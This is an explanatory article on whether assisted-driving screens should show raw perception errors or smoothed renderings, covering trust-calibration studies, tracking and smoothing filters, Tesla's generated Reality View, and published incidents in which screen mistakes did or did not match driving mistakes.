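# Showing Drivers Raw Perception Errors or Smoothed Renderings of the Road

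## What the driving screen shows and what the driver needs from it

In assisted driving, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises and remains responsible. Many cars with this feature have a screen that shows the lanes and small figures for nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The figures come from perception software, which uses camera images and other sensor data to work out what is on the road. This software makes mistakes, and the manufacturer decides how many of them the driver sees. A raw display leaves most of them visible, while a smoothed rendering filters the software's output over time and shows clean models of cars and people instead.

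Suppose two women are standing at a kerb and the screen draws one person. Tangermann's *If You Pay Attention to Tesla's FSD Map on the Dashboard* describes a press ride on which a driver pointed out a mismatch of this kind. A driver cannot tell from the screen what caused such a mismatch. The software may have failed to find the second woman. It may have merged the two into one object, which matters little while they stand together but a good deal if one steps out alone. Or it may have found both, and only the drawing is wrong. *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, a guide from the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, warns that the picture does not match one-to-one what the car detects and uses for its decisions.

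The driver could move her foot over the brake. She could learn that this car may have trouble with people who stand close together. She could also decide that the screen is often wrong and stop looking at it. If a filter had kept the second woman on the screen from a moment earlier, the picture would have been correct, but the driver would not have seen the lapse. The two questions about these displays are whether visible errors help drivers learn where the automation fails or mainly tire them, and whether a polished picture makes the car seem more capable than it is.

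### Supervisors and passengers

What a display is for depends on who is driving. The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car keeps its lane and its distance at the same time, and the chart that SAE (2021) drew up leaves no doubt about who is in charge: the person is driving, even with both feet off the pedals. From Level 3 upwards, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the system performs the complete driving task. Assisted driving in the sense that matters for these screens is Level 2. Highly automated driving, in which the car drives without supervision under set conditions, begins at Level 3, and the person inside is for that time a passenger. (Level 3 is an awkward case, because the system can ask that passenger to take over again.)

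A supervising driver needs to know when to act, but the car will not always give a warning. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) study what they call silent failures, in which the system does not detect a hazard, or plans a path that conflicts with it, and the car carries on without raising an alarm. The driver can then learn of the problem only from the road or the display.

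A passenger has no such job and mostly wants reassurance. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, describe a shift in focus from driving safety and distraction towards comfort and acceptance, and cite a survey in which 75% of people were at least slightly concerned that automated cars could fail in unexpected situations. In their own experiment, an algorithm adjusted the display based on 74 online participants' ratings of trust, predictability, perceived safety, cognitive load, looks and acceptance. Participants did not have to decide when to take the wheel, because the imagined car never needed them to.

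A calm picture can serve a passenger well but leave a driver who has to supervise the car worse off. Much of the research puts people in the passenger's role, so its findings may not apply to supervising drivers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), whose screen features in much of the public argument, is assisted driving despite its name.

### Detections and their errors

A detection is the perception software's report that an object of some type is at some place, such as a cyclist twenty metres ahead and slightly to the right. The software usually attaches a confidence score from 0 to 1, which can differ from the actual chance that the detection is right. If the software gives a score of 0.9 to a hundred supposed pedestrians and only seventy of them are people, its scores are too high.

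The screen rarely shows any of this. Not Tesla App's *Tesla to Update FSD Visualizations* explains that the car assigns a probability to each thing an object may be, and that the screen probably shows the most likely one. An object that scores 0.55 as a van and 0.40 as a lorry would then look the same on the screen as one that scores 0.99 as a van.

Perception can go wrong in several ways. In a miss, the software does not report a real object, such as a cyclist in the shadow of a bridge. In a false detection, it reports something that is not there, such as a pedestrian where a shop window reflects the opposite pavement. In a misclassification, it gives a real object the wrong type, such as labelling a wheelie bin as a person. These errors differ greatly in their consequences. A miss in the car's path can kill someone, while a false detection may lead to needless braking. Mistaking a van for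 a lorry will often change nothing, but mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian could make the car predict much slower movement. Some displays also show when the software cannot identify an object. According to Not a Tesla App, Tesla's display has drawn such objects as a pile of debris since one of its 2022 versions.

Flicker occurs when a drawn object appears, vanishes, jumps or changes type although the real one does not. For example, a parked car may slide sideways on the screen, or a van may turn into a lorry and back. Unsteady detections can cause this, but so can the drawing software. Teslarati reports that cars in neighbouring lanes used to jitter and rotate on Tesla's screen, and that the company's head of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, credited the later improvement to fixing a four-year-old rendering bug. A driver who had grown wary because of that jitter would have been reacting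 to a fault in the graphics rather than in the car's perception.

### Trust and the other things that studies measure

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust to what the system can do in the situation at hand. Overtrust, which is more trust than the system's abilities justify, can lead a driver to look at a phone while the car approaches something it cannot handle. A driver with too little trust, called undertrust, may brake when the car was already handling the situation, or never switch the system on.

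The words "in the situation at hand" are an important part of the definition. *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (Kunze, 2019) compares riding with an old friend who drives well to riding with a nervous young stranger. Most people relax with the friend and watch the stranger. An automated system can resemble either, depending on conditions, and the person in the driver's seat cannot easily tell which. Suppose a car copes with 99 of 100 junctions in clear light and 81 of 100 against a low sun, and its driver meets both conditions equally often. If she expects it to cope with 90 of 100 everywhere, she is right on average, but she underestimates the car in clear light and overestimates it against a low sun, and only the overestimate is likely to hurt anyone.

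Good performance makes this harder. InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving Review* reports only about two safety-related interventions during a whole test and says the car felt like a real self-driving car, but still advises against buying it because it is not one. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian uses his own accident to argue that near-perfect performance makes drivers complacent. Tangermann reports that the US road-safety regulator found that drivers using Tesla's system were not engaged enough in driving.

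An experiment on displays can measure several things that sound like "the driver understands the car better", and discussions often run them together.

In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) showed 41 people real footage of a city drive, with and without coloured overlays marking the objects that the software recognised, including its errors. Average trust, as reported on a questionnaire, was 3.31 without the overlays and 3.32 with them. The overlays may have had no effect, or they may equally have made some people warier and others more confident. One participant wrote that the overlays revealed "how bad the recognition still works" and that he or she had trusted the car too much without them. Whether or not average trust changes, researchers cannot tell if people's trust is calibrated without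 comparing it with what the system could do.

Situation awareness is knowing what is around and what will happen next. Researchers can measure it by stopping a simulation and asking where the other vehicles are, or by having people rate their own awareness afterwards. The 2021 study used self-ratings, which rose on average from 16.61 to 21.02 with the overlays, but a person can feel well informed and be wrong. Researchers also want awareness to have different effects. Colley and colleagues expected passengers with good awareness to be less inclined to grab the wheel, which is desirable if the car is driving itself. Wang and colleagues, who study assisted driving, value awareness because it leads drivers to take over.

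Workload, the effort that the task demands, did not change significantly in the 2021 study. Kunze found that a visual display of the system's uncertainty improved trust calibration and awareness but also raised perceived effort, because people checked the display more often. For a passenger, extra effort is only a drawback. A supervisor's job requires some effort, so a rise in workload is harder to judge and its effect depends largely on whether the additional glances go to the road or to the screen.

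Correct intervention means that the driver takes over when the system would otherwise fail and leaves it alone when it would not. Both parts matter, because a driver who takes over at every junction catches every failure there without having learned where the system fails. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond 10% of its travel. The takeover had to come within about ten seconds after the hazard, or a cue to it, came into view. They recorded takeovers at other times as errors. Of the four outcomes, only correct intervention shows directly that a driver has found an automation limit, a condition in which the system is likely to fail and the driver must act.

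In the same experiment, 48 drivers each faced six silent failures in a simulator. Boxes around detected objects raised the drivers' ratings of their own awareness. A line marking the car's planned path raised their trust ratings by about 16 points, where individual ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these trust ratings just after the automation had failed, so a higher rating does not prove better judgement. Neither display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over.

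Drivers who reported more awareness took over more successfully, and according to the statistical model, the displays helped indirectly by raising that awareness. This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Avoiding a pedestrian could itself have led them to report more awareness. On the other hand, only twelve drivers used each version of the display, so the study could easily have missed a moderate direct effect.

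Trust can also rise or fall while behaviour improves. Colley and colleagues describe two older experiments with simple indicators of uncertainty. Beller and colleagues showed a human-like symbol when the system reached its limits. Drivers had more time left before a collision when they took over, and their trust rose. Helldin and colleagues used abstract bars. Drivers took control sooner, but their trust fell, so someone who looked only at the trust scores would have judged the display a failure.

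### Show the errors, hide them, or select

Drivers cannot memorise a system's limits, some of which, as Kunze points out, its developers may not know either. Real failures are too rare and too dangerous to learn from. Errors on a screen are more frequent and usually harmless, so the argument for showing them is that drivers could learn from each mismatch between the screen and the view through the windscreen. Colley and colleagues left the flicker in their overlays to convey how unsure the recognition was. The argument depends on the errors being informative. Drivers learn something useful if the car misses pedestrians on the screen in the same conditions in which it drives badly around them, but they are misled if the pedestrians vanish because of a graphics bug.

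One argument for hiding the errors is that drivers can only glance at the screen. A steady picture is quicker to read, and a parked car that jitters on the screen draws the eye to an object that needs no attention. One participant in the 2021 study asked for plain outlines and as little flicker as possible. Even Wang and colleagues, who wanted drivers to notice missing detections, designed their display to avoid distracting flicker and left out numerical confidence scores to avoid overloading people.

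There is also a commercial motive. Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta 10.12 will receive more detailed vehicle models* links a strong grasp of what the car can detect to more confidence in its self-driving abilities. Whether more confidence is good depends on how much the driver already had and how much the car's abilities justify. According to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Tesla's Reality View recreates the street around the car in real time. DaSilva (2026) has already complained, in the headline *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*, that it competes with the road for the driver's attention.

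A selective display would drop the harmless errors and still signal when the system is unsure. Researchers have long treated these as separate aims. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) cites some proposals to show a car's capabilities to improve trust, and others to show its uncertainty to calibrate trust. Kunze moved the uncertainty signal into the driver's peripheral vision, which reduced monitoring effort in a simulator while preserving the signal's benefits.

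Selection, however, requires a person or some software to identify which moments matter. In a silent failure, the system may have no sign that anything is wrong, and so no uncertainty to signal. A display of plain detections can still help then, because the driver can notice that a pedestrian she sees through the windscreen is missing from the screen, if she looks at both in time.

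## How a detection becomes a picture on the screen

When a pedestrian is missing from the screen, the fault can lie at several points between the cameras and the display. In a typical smoothed rendering, the software turns camera frames into detections, discards the weak ones, links the rest from frame to frame, smooths their positions and types, and draws a ready-made 3D figure at each position. Every step hides some errors, and most can add new ones. Carmakers tune these steps differently and sometimes combine two of them.

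### From camera frames to a list of objects

A Tesla's cameras supply 36 full-resolution frames per second, according to Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024), a copy of Tesla's release notes for a December 2024 version of FSD. A neural network turns the frames into a list of detections, each with a position, size, heading, type and confidence score.

The Chinese 钛媒体 article *四大工程秘密* ("four engineering secrets") describes how Tesla's software used to process camera images in two stages. The first stage projected the images from all the cameras into a three-dimensional grid and worked out which cells were occupied. The second used separate branches of the network to find lane lines, vehicles and pedestrians.

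If the network fails to detect an object at all, the object never gets onto the list. It has no score, so no later step can draw it faintly or mark it as doubtful. This is the most serious kind of miss, and the screen shows only empty road where the object is.

Software can also lose an object that it has found. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for one object and keep only the box with the highest score, which usually stops one person from appearing on the screen as two. To decide whether two boxes are duplicates, the software divides the area they share by the total area they cover. Mistaking two people for duplicates could explain why the screen shows only one of the two women at the kerb. Suppose that in the camera image their boxes are equally tall and 60 pixels wide, and share 40 pixels of that width. Together the boxes cover a width of 80 pixels, so the ratio is 40/80,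 or 0.5. If the software treats boxes with a ratio above 0.45 as duplicates, it deletes one woman's box.

### One pedestrian in eight frames

The software then applies a display threshold, so the screen shows only detections whose score reaches a set value. This removes many false detections, such as a reflection in a shop window that scores 0.3, but it also removes real objects with low scores. If the threshold is 0.5, a cyclist who scores 0.45 is not shown, and it looks to the driver as if the software missed her, although it did detect her.

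A fixed threshold can make an object flicker on the screen when its detection score hovers around the threshold. Suppose a pedestrian stands in the same place for eight frames while his score moves between 0.22 and 0.64. The table shows whether the screen would draw him under three rules.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.64 | |
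| Draw at 0.5 or above | on | on | off | on | off | off | on | on | 4 |
| Start at 0.6, stop below 0.3 | on | on | on | on | on | off | off | on | 2 |
| Stop only after three successive frames below 0.5 | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | 0 |

With the single threshold, the figure switches off or on four times. At 36 frames per second, all of this happens in 0.22 seconds, and the driver sees the pedestrian figure flicker.

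The second rule starts drawing a figure at one score and stops at a lower one. Thermostats use the same method to keep the heating from switching on and off around a single temperature. The figure now stays on the screen through the dips to 0.41 and 0.38 and disappears only when the score falls to 0.22. The drawback is a small delay in frame 7, where a score of 0.57 would be enough to bring the figure back under the single threshold, but this rule keeps it off until the score is back above 0.6.

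The third rule requires tracking, which means linking detections in successive frames to the same object. The software predicts each tracked object's position in the new frame from its last position and speed. It then pairs each prediction with the nearest suitable detection and corrects the track. If no detection matches a prediction, the software can keep the track for a few frames and draw the object at its predicted position.

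In the example, the score never stays below 0.5 for three frames in a row, so the software never drops the track. The driver sees a solid figure and can't tell that the score was below 0.5 in three of the eight frames. Tracking hides these short misses, which makes the picture more accurate here because the pedestrian was there the whole time. If he had walked behind a wall after frame 4, the same rule would have kept him on the screen two frames too long.

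Trackers often have a rule for starting a track as well, because false detections tend to be brief. If the software requires three successive frames at 0.5 or above before it draws anything, a reflection that lasts one or two frames never appears. This pedestrian doesn't appear either, because his score reaches 0.5 in frames 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8, but never in three frames in a row. The same eight scores can therefore produce a solid figure or no figure at all, depending on whether the software was already tracking him when they began.

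Tracking can also confuse one object with another. When two cyclists pass close to each other, the software may attach each new detection to the wrong track, so the cyclists swap identities. If the screen uses the same figure for every cyclist, nobody in the car will notice the swap.

### Steadier figures arrive later

Even an object that stays on the screen can jump about, because the software places it slightly differently in every frame. A common remedy is exponential smoothing:

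s_t = a·c_t + (1 − a)·s_(t−1)

Here c_t is the new measurement in frame t, which can be a confidence score or a coordinate, s_t is the smoothed value, and a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 1, the software uses only the newest measurement. With a = 0.3, the newest measurement counts for 30% and earlier measurements together count for 70%, with older ones counting less.

With a = 0.3, the pedestrian's smoothed score starts at 0.62. The second value is 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.62, or about 0.60, and the third is 0.54, so the figure now stays on the screen in the third frame despite the raw score of 0.41. But the smoothed score falls below 0.5 in frame 6, which has the lowest raw score, and does not recover until frame 8.

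A smaller a gives a calmer picture, but the delay grows quickly. The next table is also illustrative and uses a display threshold of 0.5 throughout. The third column concerns a new pedestrian whose raw score jumps from 0 to 0.9 and stays there. The fourth shows the fraction of random jitter in an object's position that remains, √(a/(2 − a)), if the errors in successive frames are independent. The last column shows how far the drawing trails an object moving at a constant speed, (1 − a)/a frames.

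| a | Switches in the eight frames | New pedestrian appears in | Jitter left | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 4 | frame 1 | 100% | none |
| 0.5 | 4 | frame 2 | 58% | 1 frame |
| 0.3 | 2 | frame 3 | 42% | 2.3 frames |
| 0.1 | 0 | frame 8 | 23% | 9 frames |

With a = 0.1 the flicker is gone, but the new pedestrian appears seven frames late. At 36 frames per second that is about 0.19 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 metres. A vehicle approaching at 10 metres per second would appear 2.5 metres behind its measured position. Drivers may not notice this lag on a small screen, but a supervisor who glances at the display has little time to spare.

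Better filters reduce the lag by estimating an object's speed and moving the drawing forward to match. This works well while the speed stays steady, but when a van brakes hard, the drawn van may keep moving at the old speed for a moment before the filter corrects its estimate.

Smoothing removes random errors but not constant ones. If the software places every cyclist half a metre too far to the right, the average of many frames will be off by the same amount. The smoothed cyclist moves steadily along the wrong line, and without jitter, the driver sees less reason to doubt the position shown.

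Software can smooth an object's type in a similar way, for example by taking a majority vote over the last few frames. Suppose five frames give van, lorry, van, lorry, van. A raw display would change the figure four times, whereas the vote gives a van. If the object really is a van, the vote hides two misclassifications. If it is a lorry, the vote discards two correct classifications and shows the driver a steady error. In both cases, the driver can no longer see that the classification was unstable.

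### Stock models

Once the software has a list of objects, it has to draw them. According to 钛媒体, the whole industry used roughly the same method for nearly a decade. The driving computer sent boxes, object types and lane lines to a second chip, which runs the car's screens. There, a 3D engine like those used in video games arranged ready-made models from a library into a scene. Tesla used Godot, while other carmakers commonly chose Unity or Unreal Engine.

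The library of stock models hides errors in shape. If the software makes a car's box 20% too long in one frame and 10% too short in the next, the screen shows neither error because the stock model has a fixed length. A standing figure likewise cannot show a pedestrian's posture. When a parked van hides half of a cyclist, the perception software may detect only a head and shoulders, but the screen shows a complete person and bicycle.

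The details of a car drawn on the screen come from whoever designed the vehicle model. In *Tesla may release more detailed vehicle visualizations soon*, Rodriguez Morrison describes how Tesla redesigned its vehicle models in an FSD version released in May 2022. The new saloon model, which had wheels, windows and a glass roof, replaced one that resembled Tesla's own Model S. The glass roof on the screen did not show whether the car in front had one, and the improved drawing was not evidence of better perception.

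A library also lacks models for some objects. The software may detect something lying in the road, but if no model fits, the display has to leave it out, use the closest match or show a general symbol.

### The jitter that Tesla fixed in October 2024

The graphics software can introduce errors of its own. For example, Ashok Elluswamy attributed the jittering cars on Tesla's screen to an old rendering bug. Klender (2024) reports in *Tesla just fixed a four-year-old bug with Full Self-Driving visualization* that in early October 2024, owners who had installed FSD version 12.5.6 began posting videos in which the traffic moved smoothly.

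The bug would date from about 2020. Some detections may well have been unsteady during those years too, but the bug made it impossible to tell from the screen how much of the movement came from perception.

The evidence for Elluswamy's explanation is brief but fairly good. He was in a position to know, and his only obvious motive for wrongly blaming his own team's graphics code would be that a graphics bug sounds less alarming than a perception fault. However, he did not describe the bug. Klender, citing the site Not a Tesla App, reports that the same update also replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code, so other changes may have contributed to the smoother picture.

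### Tesla's Reality View

On 21 November 2026, Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to a first group of American customers. Its Reality View replaced the stock models with a generated rendering, whose pixels a neural network produces from the car's internal representation of the scene. Tesla's release notes, as reported in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026), describe a view from a virtual camera above the car.

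The result looks like footage from a drone following the car, with buildings, trees and street lights. The driver can swing the virtual camera around. A floating arrow overlaid on the scene marks the next turn and, as Nedelea notes, the exit the car will take from a roundabout.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in a post on X that AI was generating the video as the car drove and that Tesla was not using a game engine. Many people who saw the first videos assumed that Tesla had adopted a more powerful game engine or had stitched the camera images together. Some cars do stitch images for their parking displays, stretching the pictures from several wide-angle cameras over the inside of an imaginary bowl. The scene distorts as soon as the viewpoint moves far from the real cameras.

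Most of what is known about the method comes from Musk's posts and from Elluswamy, by then Tesla's vice-president for AI software. *不靠遊戲引擎 特斯拉車機即時生成路況* (陳, 2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, describes Musk's account. In that account, a network called the universal vision encoder first turns camera images into visual features, which are long lists of numbers that represent the scene without naming the objects in it. The encoder produces a new set 18 times per second.

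A driving model with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) then uses the features to steer, accelerate and brake, while a separate model with about 1 billion parameters uses them to make the picture.

Elluswamy's description differs slightly. 新智元's *马斯克把GTA 6搬上特斯拉！FSD端到端实时生世界，一脚油开进3A游戏* (2026) reports him as saying that the same end-to-end model that drives the car also draws the world outside. Both accounts can be true if Elluswamy counts the encoder and its two branches as one model. Musk's account is more specific. He describes a driving model and a picture model that share their input but process it separately, which affects what a mistake on the screen can reveal about the car.

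The picture model is a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise. Ordinary diffusion models do this in dozens or hundreds of steps, which would take too long in a moving car. Musk said Tesla uses a "conditional mean-flow" model. 钛媒体 traces the idea to MeanFlow, a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT published in May 2025.

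In this method, the variable t stands for the amount of noise, from 0 for a finished picture to 1 for pure noise, and z_t is the picture at that noise level. An older kind of flow model learns in which direction the picture should change at each point along the way, so it has to take a small step, check the direction and step again. MeanFlow learns u, the average direction over a whole stretch from noise level t down to a lower level r. It can then cover the stretch in one step:

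z_r = z_t − (t − r)·u

"Conditional" means that the visual features guide the model as it turns noise into a street. The result should therefore be the street the car is on rather than an arbitrary one.

Tesla's model starts each new picture by adding some noise to the last one it made, then removes the noise, guided by the newest features. This makes details likely to carry over, so a brick wall will probably stay brick from one picture to the next. If every picture began from fresh noise, small details would come out differently each time and the scene would flicker.

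The amount of added noise, t, should have much the same effect as a in exponential smoothing. In the usual form of these models, the starting point is (1 − t) × old picture + t × noise. When t is 0.2, most of the old picture survives, which keeps the scene steady but makes it harder for something new to appear. When t is 0.8, the new features and chance both have much more influence. Generated pictures still involve a trade-off between flicker and delay, but the setting now affects every pixel at once, so engineers can't adjust it for pedestrians alone.

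The model produces short clips of eight pictures, which the screen plays at 36 pictures per second. It makes one clip for every four updates of the features, which arrive at 18 per second, so four updates take as long as one clip lasts, about 0.22 seconds. As 钛媒体 points out, the next clip is ready just as the last one ends, and the driver sees continuous video with twice as many pictures as sets of features.

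This schedule also gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose the model uses only the features available when it begins a clip and needs the full 0.22 seconds to finish. The first picture would then reach the screen 0.22 seconds after those features, and the eighth about 0.42 seconds after them. At 50 km/h, the car travels 3.1 metres in 0.22 seconds and 5.8 metres in 0.42 seconds. The real figures may be lower if the model has learned to draw the scene slightly ahead of time.

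Musk has conceded that the delay is somewhat high. He expects to cut it by about 35% by feeding newer features into the model between its layers while it is still processing a clip. Anderson (2026), in *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game*, also found the new display less responsive to taps and swipes than the old one.

The hardware leaves little room for improvement. The car's computer has six accelerators for neural networks, and Musk said Reality View uses half of one. 新智元 estimates this at about 20 trillion operations per second, compared with 35 trillion for the neural processor in a 2023 iPhone. The accelerators handle almost only 8-bit whole numbers, so a standard function that such models use repeatedly takes 28 separate steps. Even so, Elluswamy said the new view needs less computing power than the old graphics. One reason is that the encoder already processes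 the camera images for driving, so the picture model can reuse its features without computing them again.

### Why a generated picture can fill a gap

钛媒体 reports that on early press drives with Reality View, lawns, trees and reflections looked very realistic, but the lettering on road signs drifted and changed shape as the car approached. Anderson reports that kerbs and lane markings also sometimes morph and shift.

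Lettering is harder to render than leaves because a small change in a stroke can turn one letter into another. The features may also leave out the exact shape of each letter, since driving correctly depends on whether a sign limits the speed to 50, not on its typeface. The picture model must fill in whatever is missing, and the result can change from one clip to the next.

The model draws one picture x from the distribution p(x | f, y), where f stands for the features and y for the previous picture. It has learned this distribution from a great deal of video, which shows which pixels tend to occur together. Nearly all the likely pictures agree when the features leave little doubt about what is there, as with a white van eight metres ahead. If the features are ambiguous, the likely pictures differ, and the model still has to produce one of them.

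The virtual camera makes such gaps unavoidable. It looks down from a place where the car has no camera, so its view includes the far side of a parked van and the pavement behind it. Suppose that in 80 of 100 comparable scenes the pavement behind such a van was empty, and in 20 a person stood there. A model that has learned these proportions well will draw an empty pavement about four times out of five and a person the rest of the time, and the picture will be sharp in either case.

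A simpler network trained to minimize its average error per pixel would blend the possibilities into a faint person, about one-fifth visible. That would look ugly, but a driver could see that something was uncertain. Diffusion models became popular in part because they avoid such blur.

Because the model starts each clip from the previous picture, its guesses persist. If it draws an empty pavement, the next clip starts with one too, and only sufficiently strong features will change it. A person drawn by mistake persists in the same way.

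World Labs, an AI company, describes its research model RTFM as a "learned renderer". The network converts input pictures into internal activations and uses them to create new views consistent with the originals, without building an explicit 3D model of the place. A new view can be consistent with the originals and still be inaccurate, because a photograph of the front of a van is compatible with either an empty or an occupied pavement behind it.

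Musk said that the world model behind Reality View is a condensed version of a nearly "pixel-perfect" one that Tesla had run in its data centres for about a year. The original generates video of realistic but nonexistent streets to train the driving software. On the driver's screen, inventing realistic detail is useful when rendering the bark of a tree but dangerous when rendering a person at the kerb.

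One clear advantage of the method over stock models is that it does not depend on a library. 新智元 describes a night drive on which a large branch lay across the lane. Reality View drew the branch, and the car backed up a little and steered around it over the grass. The old display, with no branch in its library, could at best have shown a generic obstacle.

In the process that Musk describes, the picture model receives features instead of a list of scored objects, so the pedestrian with the eight wavering scores would have no threshold to cross and no track to keep him on the screen. If the features contain only weak traces of him, the model could draw a solid figure, no figure or a shape that changes as the car approaches. With a smoothed rendering, an engineer can look up the rule that kept him in view, such as the three frames that had to pass before the software dropped him, but a generated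 rendering has no such rule.

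## What a mistake on the screen says about the car

A driver who spots a mistake on the screen wants to know whether the car is about to drive wrongly too. The answer depends on the display's faithfulness, which is how closely the picture matches the information the car uses to make driving decisions. Faithfulness differs from accuracy, which is how closely the picture matches the road. If the software misses a cyclist and the car drives as though the lane were empty, a screen showing an empty lane is inaccurate but faithful. If a tracking rule keeps the cyclist on the screen anyway, the picture is accurate but unfaithful, and a driver who relies on it is worse off.

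In 2019, Elon Musk described Tesla's display as if it faithfully showed what the car perceived. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Elon Musk*, he called it "a health check on the vehicle's perception of reality" and said that people could look out of the window to check whether the car knew what was going on.

### Four combinations of picture and action

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead. The screen either shows him or omits him, and the car either slows for him or does not. A manufacturer could measure faithfulness by counting how often each combination occurs in recorded drives. The table below uses invented counts for 100,000 such pedestrians.

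| | The car slows for him | The car does not slow |
|---|---|---|
| The screen draws him | 97,980 | 10 |
| The screen leaves him out | 2,000 | 10 |

The picture on the screen matches the car's driving in almost 98% of these cases. But the car fails 20 times, and in 10 of those the screen shows the pedestrian. A driver who trusts the car to stop for any pedestrian on the screen therefore gets no warning in half of the car's failures.

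When the screen shows a pedestrian and the car doesn't respond, the display may be at fault, because the figure came from a filter or a guess that the driving software never used. The display may also be accurate, since the car can detect a pedestrian, wrongly predict that he will wait, and drive on.

The opposite case, in which the car acts on something the screen leaves out, is safer but confusing. Nedelea reports that Sawyer Merritt, who tested version 15 of FSD for about 25 minutes, said the car braked in a car park for someone running across its path before he had seen the person. A driver may well look at the screen to see why the car braked. If the runner were missing there, the correct braking would look like a fault, and the driver might press the accelerator.

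A faithful display is most useful when the car fails to detect a pedestrian and the screen leaves him out too. Suppose he is 50 metres away and the car is doing 50 km/h. The car needs 32 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, so a driver who watches only the road learns that something is wrong when the car is 32 metres from him and still has not slowed. If she takes a second to react and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, she needs 26 metres. That leaves her 6 metres, or less than half a second, to decide. At 50 metres, 1.3 seconds earlier, she could have seen that he was missing from the screen, although glancing at it would have taken some of that time.

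### Objects that the software never found

It would be better still if the car pointed out the gap itself. The pedestrian whose score fell to 0.22 could be drawn faintly or with a question mark, but the car can't mark a pedestrian it hasn't detected. If the display marks other doubtful objects, drivers may even be more confident that the road where the undetected pedestrian stands is clear than they would be with a plain display.

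When the software finds an object and then loses it, however, the loss is evidence of a possible error. If a van disappears from the detections after three seconds of tracking, for example, the software could mark the van's last position.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), has examined crashes that involve both problems. It found that FSD had failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or had warned the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of further crashes from Tesla's answers, and in these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation, opened in October 2024, covers about 2.4 million cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA was still asking Tesla for information in July 2026.

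Tesla's system for detecting poor visibility is an attempt to work around this problem. The software can detect low sun shining into a camera without identifying the objects it has missed, so a warning about the conditions can cover objects that no marker could. The warning fails if the software also misses the glare, and it can't show the driver where to look. To spot a missing van, she has to see it through the windscreen and notice that it isn't on the screen.

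### Three mistakes on real drives

Some published incidents allow a rough check on whether a mistake on the screen went with a mistake in driving.

The screen showed two women as one person during a press ride in August 2024. Miles Klee of *Rolling Stone* was riding in a Model 3 belonging to Dan O'Dowd, a software billionaire who campaigns against FSD. The driver, Arthur Maltin, worked for a PR firm that represents O'Dowd's organisation. According to Tangermann, Maltin also pointed out cars that appeared and disappeared on the screen and parked cars that moved around on it. He had to intervene several times during the ride. The car nearly hit a recycling bin and a plastic bollard, and ran a stop sign on a slip road.

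None of these driving errors involved the women or the parked cars. The parked cars' movement on the screen may have come from Tesla's old rendering bug rather than from perception, since Tesla didn't fix that bug until October 2024, two months later. A passenger who took the faults on the screen as a sign that this car needed close watching would have been right, but she could not have predicted from them that it would run a stop sign. Maltin also had a professional interest in finding faults, and nobody counted how often the screen was correct.

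The second incident is less revealing than it first appears. On 4 January 2025, a Model Y driver posted a video from a railway crossing. According to the technology site Futurism, the screen showed the passing train as articulated lorries and then as a line of very long cars, which flickered and sometimes appeared beside the track. The car was waiting at the crossing, as it should have been. Futurism allows that the display may have lacked a train model. That would explain the picture well, because software that had measured something long and moving would have had only road vehicles to draw it with. The mistake need not affect the decision to wait, because the car should also wait for a row of lorries.

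However, Teslas have driven badly at railway crossings. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that six drivers described problems there to NBC News and four supplied videos. According to Electrek (2026), by April 2026 NBC had found more than 40 such reports on social media, and a Model 3 in California had driven through a crossing barrier at 23 mph. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a case from August in which the lights were flashing and the train was sounding its horn. The car slowed to 9 mph and then tried to cross, and the motoring journalist Lei Xing had to brake.

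The odd drawings did not reveal these failures. A car at a crossing has to respond to the lights and the barrier before the train arrives, but the drawing goes wrong only once there is a train to draw. If the display draws every train as lorries, it also does so at crossings where the car waits correctly, so the drawing can't help a driver tell a good approach from a bad one. A driver who saw the stretched cars and decided to brake at every crossing herself would have been safer, though partly by luck.

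The two errors clearly coincide only in the third incident. *Tesla FSD 12.5 Goes Rogue In Inclement Weather* (Kothari, 2024) describes a test in constant rain that the YouTube channel Out of Spec published in August 2024. Partway through the drive, the system warned that FSD was "degraded". Shortly afterwards, the screen showed a shoulder beside the road where there was only a furniture store, and the car tried to make a U-turn there.

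The simplest explanation is that one perception error led to both the drawing and the turn. If the shoulder appeared on the screen before the wheel began to move, a driver who compared the screen with the road had a specific warning. She had already had a more general warning from the message about degraded performance, which did not require her to spot anything.

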